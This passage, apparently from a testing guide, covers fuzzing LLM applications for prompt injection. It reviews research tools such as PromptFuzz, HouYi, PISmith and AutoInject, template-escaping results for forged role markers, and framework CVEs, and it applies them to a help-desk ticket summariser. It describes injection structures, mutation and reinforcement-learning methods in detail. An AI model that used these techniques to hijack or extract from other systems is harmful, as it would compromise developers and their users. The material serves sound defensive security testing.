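*Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) shows how much human checking can change a fuzzing result. Its tool, LEST, tests the claims developers make in system cards, the documents that describe a model's safety behaviour. Three annotators identified 56 safety claims in the system cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and 29 of them could be tested by sending prompts. The annotators matched these claims to 97 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, a public benchmark,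 and 17 of the 29 had at least one matching request.

LEST mutated the requests by replacing words, paraphrasing and making similar changes, which produced 1,836 new prompts after filtering. Both models received the originals and the mutated versions. Three safety classifiers labelled each response as refusal or compliance by majority vote. LEST recorded a candidate failure whenever a model refused the original but complied with a mutated version, for a total of 312.

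The researchers then checked all 312 by hand. They first asked whether the mutated prompt still had the harmful intent of the original. It did in 88 cases and didn't in 159, and the remaining 65 were unclear or left the annotators divided. For the 135 cases judged intact or unclear, they asked whether the response had really complied. Only 19 had, or 6.1% of the 312 candidates. These 19 still contradicted six of the nine claims the test could have contradicted.

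The search favored prompts that had lost their harmful intent. In a sample of 150 from all the mutated prompts, 89% kept that intent, compared with 28% of the candidates. When a mutation makes a request harmless, the model is likely to answer it, and the classifiers then report a failure. A high average across all mutated prompts is therefore weak evidence that the prompts behind the findings kept their intent.

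The human labels also have limits. The annotators reached only moderate agreement, and nobody checked the responses that the classifiers hadn't flagged, so the number of missed failures is unknown.

LEST sent its requests without a system prompt, a template or any outside data, so it tested the models' own refusals rather than any application's protections. A marker largely removes the two problems that reduced 312 to 19. If the model joins the parts of a split marker, it has followed the instruction, however much the mutators changed the wording, and no classifier has to interpret the answer. The 6.1% is therefore a poor forecast for a campaign that uses markers, but a more relevant warning for one that looks for slanted summaries and relies on judges to find them.

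### Controls

Before the search, the tester should send ordinary tickets through every variant. Any bypass the oracle reports on these tickets is a false positive. The set should include difficult tickets, such as one that quotes a suspicious email and asks whether it is genuine, or one that uses the complete marker as an order number. A correct summary may repeat that order number, so if the oracle reports a bypass there, a string match alone isn't enough to prove one.

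The opposite control checks that the oracle can report a success. The tester puts the request for the marker into the developer's task instruction, where the model should obey it. If this control fails, a campaign without successes is little evidence of security. A model can also look secure because it rarely acts. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 never succeeded under the default prompt, but the agent had often put off financial actions because the details were incomplete. The researchers then used a prompt that told it to act without asking for clarification.

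Each finding needs repeated runs, and the run that discovered it shouldn't count, because the fuzzer selected the input for succeeding that time. But repetition doesn't correct the oracle's errors. Moshood and colleagues ran each of their 312 candidates four more times, and the classifiers labeled about 80% of the new runs as compliant. Human reviewers confirmed only 6% of the candidates, so most of those labels were wrong.

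The tester should report the share of runs that succeed, because almost any weakness looks severe if one success in many attempts counts as a bypass. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a comparison in which one attack had 392 attempts at each request and the other had one. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

### Six successes in 20 runs

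Suppose a ticket produces the marker in 6 of 20 fresh runs against V1, the unprotected variant. The attack success rate is 30%, but 20 runs leave a lot of room for chance. The Wilson interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result. It contains every rate p for which the observed share p̂ lies within z standard errors of p:

|p̂ − p| ≤ z × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where n is the number of runs and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Solving for p gives the two ends:

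[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

With p̂ = 0.3 and n = 20, the calculation is as follows.

1. The denominator is 1 + 3.8416/20 = 1.1921.
2. The centre is (0.3 + 3.8416/40) / 1.1921 = 0.3960/1.1921 = 0.332.
3. The square root is √(0.3 × 0.7/20 + 3.8416/1,600) = √(0.0105 + 0.0024) = 0.1136.
4. The half-width is 1.96 × 0.1136 / 1.1921 = 0.187.
5. The interval runs from 0.332 − 0.187 to 0.332 + 0.187, or from 14.5% to 51.9%.

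As a check, the formula gives 78.6% to 95.7% for 45 successes in 50, the same interval that *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) reports for its comparison of automatic and human labels.

The interval assumes independent runs under fixed settings and accounts only for chance, not for a faulty oracle or a model that changed halfway through. It can still prevent a premature conclusion. If the same ticket succeeds in 3 of 20 runs against V3, the variant with escaping, the measured rate is half that of V1. But the interval for V3 is 5.2% to 36.0%, which overlaps widely with the interval for V1, so 20 runs of each can't show that escaping helped. With 100 runs and the same 30% success rate, the interval for V1 would narrow to 21.9% to 39.6%.

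## Checking what survives insertion into the template

Before querying the model, a tester can find out what the application does to slot text before it reaches the model. The method resembles TEFuzz's probing. The tester puts unique strings and delimiter characters into the slot, renders the prompt, and compares the result with the original text. The check takes almost no compute because it calls no model, and it needs no repeated runs because rendering code normally gives the same output for the same input.

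Three faults can let slot text act as an instruction. The template engine may execute the text as template code. The text may contain a forged role marker, so that a parser or the model treats part of the ticket as a message from someone else. Or the model may follow an instruction written as an ordinary sentence in the ticket. The first two faults leave traces in the rendered prompt, but the third does not, because the prompt looks exactly as the developer intended.

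### Running the check

1. List the characters and sequences to try: angle, square and curly brackets, colons, hashes, backticks, quotation marks, ampersands and line breaks, then the template's own delimiters and the role markers of common model families.
2. Put each one between two unique strings, so that a search of the output finds it even if it has changed.
3. Send it through the same code as a real ticket, including any cleaning and length limits. If an input filter blocks the probe, record that and render again with the filter off.
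4. Save the text at every stage, from the rendered string to the complete request that goes to the model.
5. Note whether each item came through unchanged, encoded, altered in some other way, or not at all.

Many frameworks make this easy. Microsoft's documentation for Semantic Kernel, for example, shows how to render a template in order to preview the prompt.

The tester needs to check the text at several stages because it can differ between them. Microsoft's *Enhanced templating in Semantic Kernel for Python* (2024) explains that the framework first turns a template into a mixture of plain text and XML. It sends this text directly to a text-completion service. For a chat model, it parses the text into a list of messages and converts the list to the format the provider expects. Semantic Kernel decodes slot text during that parsing, so an encoded angle bracket should stay encoded for a completion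 model but reach a chat model as the original character. A tester who looked only at the rendered string would wrongly conclude that the chat model never sees the bracket.

In the message list, an original bracket inside the user's message may look like failed escaping when it is only the result of this decoding. The tester should therefore count the messages and check the role and content type of each. Content type matters because injected text can change a message without creating a new one. In one of Microsoft's examples of unencoded input, the slot text closes the text element around it and adds an image to the same message.

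Every slot needs its own probe because Microsoft's Semantic Kernel lets developers switch encoding off for one variable, for the function results in one template, or for every template that a program creates. A clean result for the ticket's body therefore doesn't cover its subject line. According to Microsoft's *Encoding Changes for Template Arguments in Semantic Kernel* (2025), a developer who passes structured data, such as a customer record with several fields, must encode each field by hand and then switch automatic encoding off for the whole record. If the developer forgets one field, it can enter the prompt raw without an error. Putting a different unique string in each field would show which one was missed.

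In the ticket summariser, V1, V2 and V4 should pass a copied role marker through unchanged, and V3 should encode its angle brackets. V2 also needs a probe that contains its closing delimiter. If that delimiter is random, rendering the template twice will show whether it changes. A very long ticket is a useful probe for V4, because a length limit on the whole prompt could cut off the repeated instruction at the end and leave the ticket intact.

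### When the engine executes slot text

A template engine normally runs the template and copies slot values in as data. It can execute text in a ticket if the application pastes the ticket into the template before rendering, or renders the finished prompt a second time. To check for this, a tester can add a harmless expression in the engine's syntax to the ticket, such as a reference to a variable with a known value. If the value appears in the rendered prompt, the engine executed the expression. Missing braces are another sign. According to Microsoft, Semantic Kernel's version of Handlebars outputs a name that matches no function or variable as plain text without its braces.

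LangChain, a Python framework for LLM applications, had a related flaw that GitLab's *CVE-2025-65106* (2025) dates to 20 November 2025. OSV's *LangChain Vulnerable to Template Injection via Attribute Access in Prompt Templates* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes the flaw. One of LangChain's template formats puts variable names in braces. LangChain also accepted expressions there that access parts of a Python object, and evaluated them when it filled in the template. Someone who could write the template could therefore read internal data from the objects passed to it. If those included chat message objects, the data could include the server's environment variables. After the fix, LangChain accepts only simple names.

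OSV's *LangChain has incomplete f-string validation in prompt templates* (8 April 2026) reports that two of LangChain's template classes, one for dictionaries and one for images, had never applied the new f-string check, and that an expression nested inside a formatting instruction could evade it. Test results for one template class are therefore poor evidence about another, even within the same framework.

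Both advisories apply only to applications that accept template strings from untrusted people. A customer who supplies only a slot value can't exploit either flaw, so the summariser is unaffected as long as its developers write the whole template and never build part of it from a ticket. OSV recommends auditing code for that mistake. According to the same entry, LangChain introduced a stricter rule for Jinja2 templates with the fix, then removed it in version 1.1.3 because it broke legitimate templates. A newer version may therefore allow more than an older one, so it is worth repeating the rendering check after each upgrade.

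Two serious flaws in Semantic Kernel in February 2026 were outside its prompt-template engine. GitLab's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026) covers one in a search tool in the Python version. Microsoft (2026) illustrates it with a hotel-finding agent. The model took a city name from the user's request and passed it to the tool, which inserted it into a line of Python code and ran the line to filter the hotels. A quotation mark in the city name could end the string early, and Python would then treat the rest as code. A blocklist was meant to catch dangerous code, but Microsoft's researchers bypassed it using Python names that weren't on the list. The repaired version accepts only a short list of safe constructs.

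This is also template escape, but it happens after the model responds. The model's output fills a slot in a second template, here a line of code, so rendering the prompt can't reveal the fault. The tester can apply the same kind of check to the tool by calling it directly with brackets and quotation marks in the argument, then intercepting the string it builds before anything runs to see whether those characters can change the code's structure. This check doesn't need a model either.

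The other flaw, GitLab's *CVE-2026-25592* (2026), was a file-download function in the .NET version that developers had accidentally offered to the model as a tool. The model could then choose where on the host computer to write a file. Here the complete request would have helped because it lists the tools the model can call, and comparing that list with the intended one would have revealed the extra function. The same check on the summariser should find an empty list.

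### Which role markers survive HTML escaping

Handlebars escapes a value for HTML when the slot uses double braces and inserts it raw when the slot uses triple braces. Handlebars' *Security* warns that HTML escaping suits only one context and doesn't make untrusted data safe in JavaScript, CSS or URLs. That list does not include prompts, which Rashidi examines in a June 2026 preprint.

The study covers six families of role marker and a control that has none. For each family, Rashidi wrote a template with that family's markers and an injected text that used the same markers to imitate a privileged message. A Python version of Handlebars then rendered the injected text with escaping on, and a script counted the types of role marker that came through byte for byte. This part involved no model.

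The trials that followed tested every combination of the seven families, raw and escaped slots, two goals and 16 scenarios. Adding 32 runs without an injection gives 480 cases per model, and three repetitions on four models make 5,760 trials. The table combines the rendering results with the trial results for one model, GPT-4o mini. Its last two columns give the share of trials in which the model printed the requested marker.

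| Family | Characters in its role markers | Types that survive escaping | Success, raw slot | Success, escaped slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No role markers | – | 88% | 90% |
| Markdown headings | Hashes | 2 of 2 | 88% | 88% |
| Speaker labels | A word and a colon | 2 of 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-2 | Square and angle brackets | 2 of 6 | 33% | 0% |
| ChatML, an OpenAI format | Angle brackets | 0 of 2 | 15% | 10% |
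| Llama-3 | Angle brackets | 0 of 3 | 56% | 12% |
| XML tags | Angle brackets | 0 of 4 | 94% | 75% |

Escaping changed every marker built from angle brackets and left colons, hashes and square brackets alone. For Markdown headings and speaker labels, the raw and escaped prompts were identical, so the choice of braces could make no difference. The paper's conclusion lists three of the seven families as fully exposed, but its table shows this for only these two. The Handlebars demonstration of escaping includes the backtick, but Rashidi's list of rewritten characters omits it. Anyone who fences tickets with backticks should therefore render a backtick in the engine the application uses to check whether it is escaped.

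The success rates changed as expected from the rendering result. On GPT-4o mini, escaping cut success with Llama-3 markers from 56% to 12% but did not change success with speaker labels. The effect was mostly hidden on GPT-3.5 Turbo because the injected text succeeded 96% of the time even without markers. Escaping therefore had little left to prevent, although success with Llama-2 markers still fell from 88% to 52%.

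Averaged over all seven families, the differences are smaller.

| Model | Marker printed, raw | Marker printed, escaped | Canary leaked, raw | Canary leaked, escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 97% | 91% | 33% | 29% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 54% | 13% | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 96% | 94% | 35% | 29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Only the drops in marker printing on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini were statistically significant. The choice of model affected the results far more than the choice of slot. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the injected text in none of its 1,344 injected trials. GPT-4.1 mini followed it much more often than the older GPT-4o mini, so switching to a newer model can make an unchanged template less safe.

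The templates passed the same role markers to every model, so the zeros for Claude Haiku 4.5 don't measure template quality. If the developers later changed models, the templates would still pass those markers through. The zeros also come from fixed injected texts that nobody adapted after a failure.

### How far the Handlebars result extends

The rendering result should hold for any application that uses the same escaping. The success rates deserve much less confidence because they come from a single-author preprint. In addition, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini are outdated models from before 2025, and the two more recent models are small.

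Each percentage for a single family comes from 16 scenarios run three times each, for a total of 48 trials. For Llama-3 markers on GPT-4o mini, 56% and 12% correspond to about 27 and 6 successes. Because the repetitions used identical prompts, each scenario can instead be counted once, which gives roughly 9 of 16 against 2 of 16. The Wilson intervals are then 33% to 77% and 3% to 36%, which just overlap, so Rashidi reports the direction of these differences and doesn't claim significance for individual families.

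The study also never tried a plain instruction inside the Llama-3 template, because its control used a template without role markers. The 12% is the success rate of an attacker who keeps using markers that escaping has broken. A sensible attacker would drop them, and the control's 90% suggests that this could work much better. But the templates differ, so these data don't show how much of the difference in success comes from the markers and how much from the template. A tester can add the missing comparison with little extra work by running plain instructions against both V1 and V3.

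Every trial sent the whole rendered template as one user message, as the summariser does. According to the preprint, Semantic Kernel handles Handlebars templates this way too, but that framework can split a prompt into separate messages for a chat model, so the results are weaker evidence about how it behaves. The preprint also calls Handlebars the framework's default template format, but Microsoft lists it as an option and Semantic Kernel's own format as the default.

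The single message may understate the danger for models on the tester's own hardware. Rashidi's forged markers went through a commercial chat service and arrived as ordinary text. Some local software converts the same characters into real control tokens, which would give the model a genuine change of role. Rashidi expects raw slots to be riskier in that case but didn't test it. Testers who run a model locally can check the token sequence to see whether a marker in the ticket became a control token.

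### Matching the escaping to the markers

Semantic Kernel's escaping for Liquid, another template format, is designed for the role markers in use. Its Liquid templates mark each speaker with a role name and a colon, which HTML escaping would leave unchanged. *Mitigating Prompt Injection in Liquid Templates* (LittleLittleCloud, 2024), a code change from May 2024, therefore encodes every colon in slot text before rendering. After the framework splits the prompt into messages, it restores the colons, so the model reads the ticket as the customer wrote it.

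The method depends on that order. If an application restored the colons before splitting the messages, a forged label would work again. An already encoded colon is worth adding to the probes because the message list would show whether any later stage decodes it too early.

No parser processes the summariser's prompt after rendering, and the model may still recognise an encoded marker. The 75% success rate for escaped XML tags fits that explanation, but it fits equally well if the model ignores the tags and follows the sentence between them. "Changed" in the rendering log therefore means only that the exact characters didn't reach the model. Test cases are needed to show whether the model still acts on the encoded version. Rashidi advises keeping escaping on and also separating instructions from data structurally.

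### Attackers who control the chat template

In TemplateFuzz, Shen and colleagues change five parts of the model's chat template: the system message, the earlier conversation, the role markers, the delimiters between messages, and the text that opens the model's reply. Their main experiment used 12 open models, and anyone who runs an open model can edit its template. A customer whose ticket is inserted into a help-desk prompt can't edit the template, so success in that experiment doesn't indicate that an attack written in a ticket would work.

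They also tested five commercial models whose chat templates users couldn't set, so they put imitation template text in the prompt instead. The reported average success rate was 90%. This is closer to forging a role marker in a slot, but the attacker still wrote the user's whole request, and the experiment didn't include a developer's template with protections around a slot. For a prompt-template test, it is mainly useful as a source of structural elements to add to the list of probes.

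### A clean prompt that still fails

The control in the Handlebars study tested how often GPT-4o mini obeyed injected text that contained no role marker. The model obeyed about nine times in ten with either kind of slot.

Suppose the summariser's V3 encodes every angle bracket in every field, and its message list contains exactly one user message. The tester can then rule out an intact copy of the template's role markers as the cause of a later success. If a ticket still produces the success marker, the model probably followed the ticket's wording or recognised the encoded structure. Rerunning the ticket without the encoded role markers would help to show which.

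## Generating, mutating and selecting test inputs

The rendering check works through a finite list of characters, but the possible wordings of an instruction can't all be listed, so a tester has to search for the ones the model obeys. The search needs seeds, mutators to change them, and a rule for dividing the query budget among the seeds.

### Sources of seeds

PromptFuzz started from attacks written by players of Tensor Trust, an online game in which people protect their own accounts with a prompt and try to break into others'. Yu and colleagues drew 80 attacks for each of two goals. In extraction, the input has to make the model reveal a secret access code, like the summariser's canary. In hijacking, it has to make the model print a fixed phrase, like the marker.

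For comparison, they took five inputs for each goal from other public collections that weren't written with these protections in mind. The best of the five extracted the code under 6.7% of the protections, and the best Tensor Trust seed did so under 20.7%. For hijacking, the rates were close, at 19.3% and 18.0% respectively. The best Tensor Trust seed was chosen from 80 inputs rather than five, which gives it an advantage, so the gap in extraction doesn't prove that game submissions make better seeds.

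A varied collection of seeds bypasses many more protections than a few strong ones. Together, the 80 seeds bypassed 74.7% of the extraction protections at least once, while the five strongest bypassed only 44.0% between them. Weak seeds can also have strong descendants. When Yu and colleagues traced their most successful inputs back to the original seeds, some of those seeds had very low success rates, and one descendant was ten times as successful as its ancestor.

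An organisation that has tested the application before can add its own red-team submissions. These need little adapting, and rerunning them also checks that old bypasses still fail, but they reflect the habits of whoever wrote them. Inputs from any collection may have a goal other than producing the campaign's marker, so the tester has to replace that goal before using them.

A language model can also write seeds from a description of the application. *In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing for Real-Time Prompt Injection Testing in Agentic AI Browsers*, from October 2025, describes a fuzzer with 248 preset web pages in 12 categories. The fuzzer can also describe the test to a model and ask for a new page in a fixed format, with a title, visible text, hidden text for the AI and link text. An attack succeeds if the browser's assistant clicks the link. The fuzzer picks a random preset 30% of the time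 and otherwise asks the model to rework a page that did well. For the summariser, the description would cover what the product does, who writes the tickets and what the marker is. It would leave out the template's wording, which a customer can't see.

The paper explains how to build such a generator but is poor evidence of how well one works. Its abstract reports that AI browsers failed in 58% to 74% of cases by the tenth round, but those figures come from a table labelled as a projection, and the test agent was an in-house simulation. The paper also compares three generator models, reporting 5, 8 and 15 successes in 100 attempts each, but describes these data as illustrative. It says a chi-square test of these counts could give 8.47, a significant difference, but its own formula gives 5.64, just below the 5.99 needed for significance. It also claims that a model produced an urgent security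 warning unprompted, although the request had specified a suspicious-activity alert.

Liu, Deng and colleagues introduced HouYi in *Prompt Injection Attack against LLM-Integrated Applications* (2023). To use it, the tester first studies how the application answers ordinary requests, then writes inputs with three parts: an opening that resembles what the application usually receives, a separator meant to make the model treat the opening as finished, and the injected request. For the summariser, the opening could be a believable complaint about a late refund. The tester can then change one part at a time to see which change matters.

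### Five mutators

PromptFuzz's five mutators are all requests to a language model. They come from GPTFuzz, an earlier jailbreak fuzzer that Yu, Lin and colleagues (2024) published under the new name *LLM-Fuzzer*.

| Mutator | What the model does | Effect on a ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Generate | Writes a new text in a similar style with different content | A billing complaint becomes a delivery complaint with a similar request inside |
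| Crossover | Blends two texts | The story of one ticket carries the request of another |
| Expand | Writes three sentences to go at the beginning | The request gets a longer introduction |
| Shorten | Condenses long sentences and keeps the meaning | The request takes up more of the ticket |
| Rephrase | Rewords sentences and keeps the meaning | A filter that looks for known phrases may miss it |

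No single mutator was essential to LLM-Fuzzer. Removing them one at a time lowered its best success rate from 57.8% to between 51.4% (without Expand) and 55.6% (without Rephrase). Expansions can also accumulate, as in one successful PromptFuzz input where two rounds added six short instructions to respect new guidelines before the seed.

A mutator is itself a small LLM application with a slot for the seed. PromptFuzz's mutator templates put delimiters around the seed and include a note that the model need not follow the instructions inside, but these are two of the protections under test. A strong seed may get past them and make the mutator model print the marker instead of writing a new ticket. A mutator can also lose the request while rewording it, as happened to many of the harmful prompts that Moshood and colleagues checked. If the marker is split, a simple string search can confirm that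 the new ticket still contains both parts before the tester uses any queries on it.

### The preparation stage

PromptFuzz first tests seeds and mutators to decide which ones to prioritize in the main search. It runs these tests against practice protections, which resemble the target's protections but aren't used in the main search. Yu and colleagues keep the two sets separate because a real attacker wouldn't know the target's exact wording.

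PromptFuzz applies each of the five mutators once to each of the 80 seeds, producing 400 new inputs. It then sends every input to the model under each of 50 practice protections, which takes 20,000 queries.

- A seed's score is the success rate of its five mutants over 5 × 50 = 250 queries. The 50 best seeds go on to the main search.
- A mutator's score is its success rate over 80 × 50 = 4,000 queries, and this becomes its weight in later random draws.
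- For each mutator, PromptFuzz stores the 20 mutants that beat the most protections, to use as examples.

A seed's score comes from its mutants' success rather than its own, so a weak seed can survive if its mutants do well. But the score depends on only five mutants, so a few unlucky rewordings can eliminate a good seed.

### The focus stage

The main search repeats six steps until the budget runs out.

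1. Choose a seed from the pool, using the UCB rule explained below.
2. Draw a mutator at random, with the better ones more likely to come up.
3. Find the three stored examples for that mutator that are most similar to the seed. PromptFuzz compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.
4. Ask the mutator model to change the seed, and include the three examples in the request.
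5. Send the new input to the model under each of the 150 target protections in turn, and stop early if it does badly.
6. Add the input to the pool if it beat at least one protection and wasn't stopped early, then update the seed's score.

Yu and colleagues allowed 150,000 queries for each goal, which cost about $30 with GPT-3.5 Turbo. This covers 1,000 inputs tested against all 150 protections, or more inputs if many of the tests are stopped early. The mutator adds little to the cost, since each call to it produces an input that needs up to 150 calls to the target.

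They also suggest a limit of 2,000 queries, because the hijacking results levelled off at about that point. But each input takes 150 queries, so 2,000 queries cover only 13 inputs. The search seems unlikely to have finished that soon, so the figure is not a reliable basis for a tester's query budget.

### Dropping weak inputs early

Let D be the number of target protections, b the best success rate of any input so far, and ε a coefficient, which Yu and colleagues set to 0.5. When an input has faced k protections and beaten s of them, the algorithm drops it if

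s + (D − k) < D × b × ε.

The left side is the largest number of successes the input could still reach, and the right side is the number it needs. With 150 protections, a best rate of 0.6 and a coefficient of 0.5, an input needs 150 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 45 successes. The rule drops it at its 106th failure, when it can reach at most 44. An input that never succeeds therefore uses 106 queries instead of 150. At the start of the search b is 0, so the rule drops nothing, and it becomes stricter as better inputs appear.

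The paper's prose gives a different rule, which drops an input after D × b × ε failures, or 45 in this example. That rule could discard an input that would fail 45 times and succeed the other 105, a record success rate of 70%. It also becomes more lenient as the best rate rises, while the paper describes a rule that becomes stricter. The paper's claim that a larger coefficient stops more inputs is likewise true only of the algorithm, so the algorithm is the better guide for reimplementing PromptFuzz.

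In this example, early stopping saves at most 44 of 150 queries per input. Keeping weak inputs out of the seed pool may matter more. The selection rule gives high priority to seeds that have been selected only a few times, so a weak new seed can use up several rounds of mutation before its score falls.

### Choosing the next seed

If the fuzzer always picked the seed with the best record, it could miss a better one that had been unlucky in its first few turns. UCB1 (upper confidence bound) deals with this by adding a bonus for seeds that have had few turns:

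score = average success rate + √(2 ln N / n),

where n is the number of times the fuzzer has chosen this seed and N is the total number of choices among the seeds it competes with. The fuzzer picks the seed with the highest score. Suppose three seeds have shared 100 turns.

| Seed | Turns (n) | Average success rate | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| B | 30 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
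| C | 10 | 0.10 | 0.96 | 1.06 |

C goes next despite having the worst record, because its ten turns so far are weak evidence. If its next three mutants fail against every protection, C's average falls to 0.08 and its score to 0.92, so B, whose score is now 0.96, gets the following turn.

PromptFuzz applies the formula in a tree whose first layer is the original seeds. Each mutant that enters the pool becomes a child of the seed it came from. The fuzzer starts at the top and moves to the highest-scoring child at each layer, with a fixed chance of stopping before it reaches the bottom, so it can return to an older text. LLM-Fuzzer sets this chance at 10% and gives smaller rewards deeper in the tree, to avoid using the whole budget on one branch. It subtracts 0.1 from a mutant's success rate for each node on the path, but a successful mutant always receives a reward of at least 0.2. A mutant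 with a success rate of 0.8 at the end of a four-node path therefore receives 0.4. AgentVigil also uses this kind of tree search.

The best evidence for choosing seeds by their past results comes from LLM-Fuzzer's jailbreak tests on Llama-2, a model from 2023. The best input succeeded 34.3% of the time with random selection and 29.2% when the seeds took turns, compared with 53.8% with plain UCB, 50.2% with an ordinary tree search and 57.8% with LLM-Fuzzer's modified tree search. The advantage over random selection is large, but the four-point gap between plain UCB and the modified tree search is close to the normal variation between runs (a standard deviation of 3.0 points), so plain UCB is a reasonable place to start.

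UCB helps much less when almost every test input fails. With 50 seeds and 1,000 turns, a seed that succeeds 5% of the time would get only about 13% more turns than one that always fails, which is little different from picking seeds in rotation.

### Results on GPT-3.5

Yu and colleagues tested PromptFuzz on GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2024, so the results are dated. The table gives three success rates for each goal. "Best" is the share of the 150 protections that the most successful single input bypassed, "top five" is the share that at least one of the five best inputs bypassed, and "any" is the share that at least one input bypassed. GCG is a white-box method that uses gradients to find a string of characters. The researchers ran it on other models that they could inspect, then tried the resulting strings on GPT-3.5.

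| Method | Extraction: best | Top five | Any | Hijacking: best | Top five | Any |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 starting seeds | 20.7% | 44.0% | 74.7% | 18.0% | 38.7% | 80.0% |
| GCG | 0.7% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 3.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Adapted GPTFuzz | 35.3% | 62.0% | 80.0% | 52.7% | 77.3% | 94.7% |
| PromptFuzz | 64.9% | 84.0% | 92.9% | 75.3% | 86.0% | 98.5% |

The comparison with GPTFuzz is the fairest, because both fuzzers had the same query budget and Yu and colleagues averaged five runs of each. The starting seeds had far fewer chances to succeed. PromptFuzz also chose its best input using the same 150 results that determine that input's score, so the score overestimates how well it would work against new protections.

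Results on new targets varied widely. PromptFuzz's inputs took seventh place in the Tensor Trust competition with a leaderboard attack success rate of only 14.1%, although the targets included some of the best-protected players. Yu and colleagues also adapted six extraction inputs to ask for the system prompt and tried them on 20 popular LLM applications. One of the six worked on 13 applications, nine of the ten in OpenAI's store and four of the ten in a rival store.

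### Which parts of PromptFuzz mattered

Yu and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time and measured the best input's success rate again.

| Version | Extraction | Hijacking |
|---|---|---|
| Full PromptFuzz | 64.9% | 75.3% |
| Without seed ranking | 58.9% | 41.3% |
| Without mutator weights | 60.7% | 72.0% |
| Without examples | 61.3% | 57.3% |
| With random instead of similar examples | 62.7% | 73.0% |
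| Without early stopping | 60.9% | 40.7% |

Seed ranking and early stopping each made a difference of about 34 points in hijacking, and examples made a difference of about 18. Mutator weights and the choice of similar examples made little difference in hijacking or extraction, so a tester building a simpler fuzzer can leave them out at first. Extraction results fell by only two to six points in every version, and the smaller drops could be chance, since the standard deviation between runs was two to four points.

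It is hard to explain why removing only seed ranking or only early stopping dropped PromptFuzz below adapted GPTFuzz, which has none of these features and reached 52.7% in hijacking. The features must interact, perhaps because examples taken from successful mutants push the search towards similar inputs unless something else removes the weak ones. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

### Protections that no seed defeated

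Yu and colleagues ran PromptFuzz only against the protections that none of the starting seeds had beaten, which were 38 of the 150 extraction protections and 30 of the 150 hijacking protections. The best single input beat 23.7% of this extraction group and 25.6% of this hijacking group. Together, the inputs beat 68.4% of the extraction group (about 26 of 38) and 96.7% of the hijacking group (29 of 30).

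A template that survives every attack in a public collection can therefore still fail under a search that starts from that collection. The 96.7% needs careful interpretation because a protection counts as beaten after one success by any input, and a long search gives each protection many chances to fail. The 25.6% is more informative because it is the result for a single input, which beat seven or eight protections that no seed had beaten.

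### Scaling the search down to one application

PromptFuzz looks for inputs that beat many protections at once, but someone testing a help desk needs to find any input that beats the template in production. An early-stopping rule based on the average success rate across all five variants could drop a ticket that succeeds only against V3. To avoid this, the tester can keep a separate best rate for each variant and replace PromptFuzz's 150 protections with repeated runs. With 20 runs per variant, a best rate of 0.6 and a coefficient of 0.5, a ticket needs six successes, so the tester can drop it at its 15th failure.

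Preparation can also use fewer queries. Thirty seeds, five mutators, five variants and two runs of each combination take 30 × 5 × 5 × 2 = 1,500 queries. A ticket that works 20% of the time has a 64% chance of failing both runs, but two runs are enough for a rough ranking because each seed's score combines 50 results.

### Training the generator

PromptFuzz never changes its mutator model, which learns only from the examples in each request. Several newer tools train the generator itself by reinforcement learning. The generator writes a group of inputs, the oracle gives each a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure, and training makes the successful kinds more likely. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Learning to Inject*, describe one such tool, AutoInject. *PISmith* describes another. Both use a training method called GRPO, which compares each reward with the rest of its group:

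Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ,

where rᵢ is the input's reward, r̄ is the group's average and σ is its standard deviation. A positive A makes similar outputs more likely, and a negative A makes them less likely. If one input in a group of eight succeeds, r̄ is 0.125 and σ is 0.33, so the success gets +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the generator learns nothing from the group. Against a strong protection, most groups fail completely.

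PISmith changes the generator's training in two ways to cope with rare successes. When the generator's outputs become too similar, it adds a reward for variety, so that the generator doesn't settle on one phrasing before finding anything that works. It also multiplies the advantage (A) of a rare success by up to about five. Against Meta-SecAlign-8B, an open model trained to resist injection, a single attempt succeeded 87% of the time, averaged over 13 benchmarks. The success rate was 57% without the extra weight on rare successes and 9% without the reward for variety.

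AutoInject uses a second model to estimate whether a new input is more likely to succeed than the best one so far. The second model's confidence in the new input becomes part of the reward, so the generator can learn something even from a group of inputs that all fail. This signal is only as accurate as the second model's estimates, which it makes without observing the target's protections in operation.

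### When training beats search

Some of PISmith's 13 benchmarks test summarisation, which is also the ticket summariser's task. On one of these, its trained generator succeeded 94% of the time with a single attempt against Meta-SecAlign-8B. Three search methods succeeded 28% to 36% of the time, and fixed hand-written attacks 4% to 5%. The generator was trained on only 100 examples from a question-answering dataset, so what it learned carried over to a different task.

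AutoInject's experiments separate the effect of training from the effect of making many attempts. Chen and colleagues compared versions on AgentDojo's banking tasks, all with the same limit of 260 queries. One version used the same small model to write inputs, but without training or the second model's comparisons.

| Target | Untrained generator | Trained, without comparisons | Full AutoInject |
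|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 90.5% | 95.1% | 97.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 17.4% | 25.0% | 36.6% |

The untrained generator was nearly as good on the easier target but less than half as good on the harder one. An evolutionary search, which keeps and mutates the best inputs much as PromptFuzz does, reached 13.9% on GPT-5-nano and almost matched AutoInject on two small open models. Chen and colleagues wrote their own version of this search because its inventors hadn't released their code, so a better version might close some of the gap.

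In the main comparison with hand-written attacks, AutoInject succeeded on 58.0% of AgentDojo's tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the target, against 23.6% for the best hand-written text. The comparison favors AutoInject, because it could try up to 260 inputs on each task while the hand-written text was fixed.

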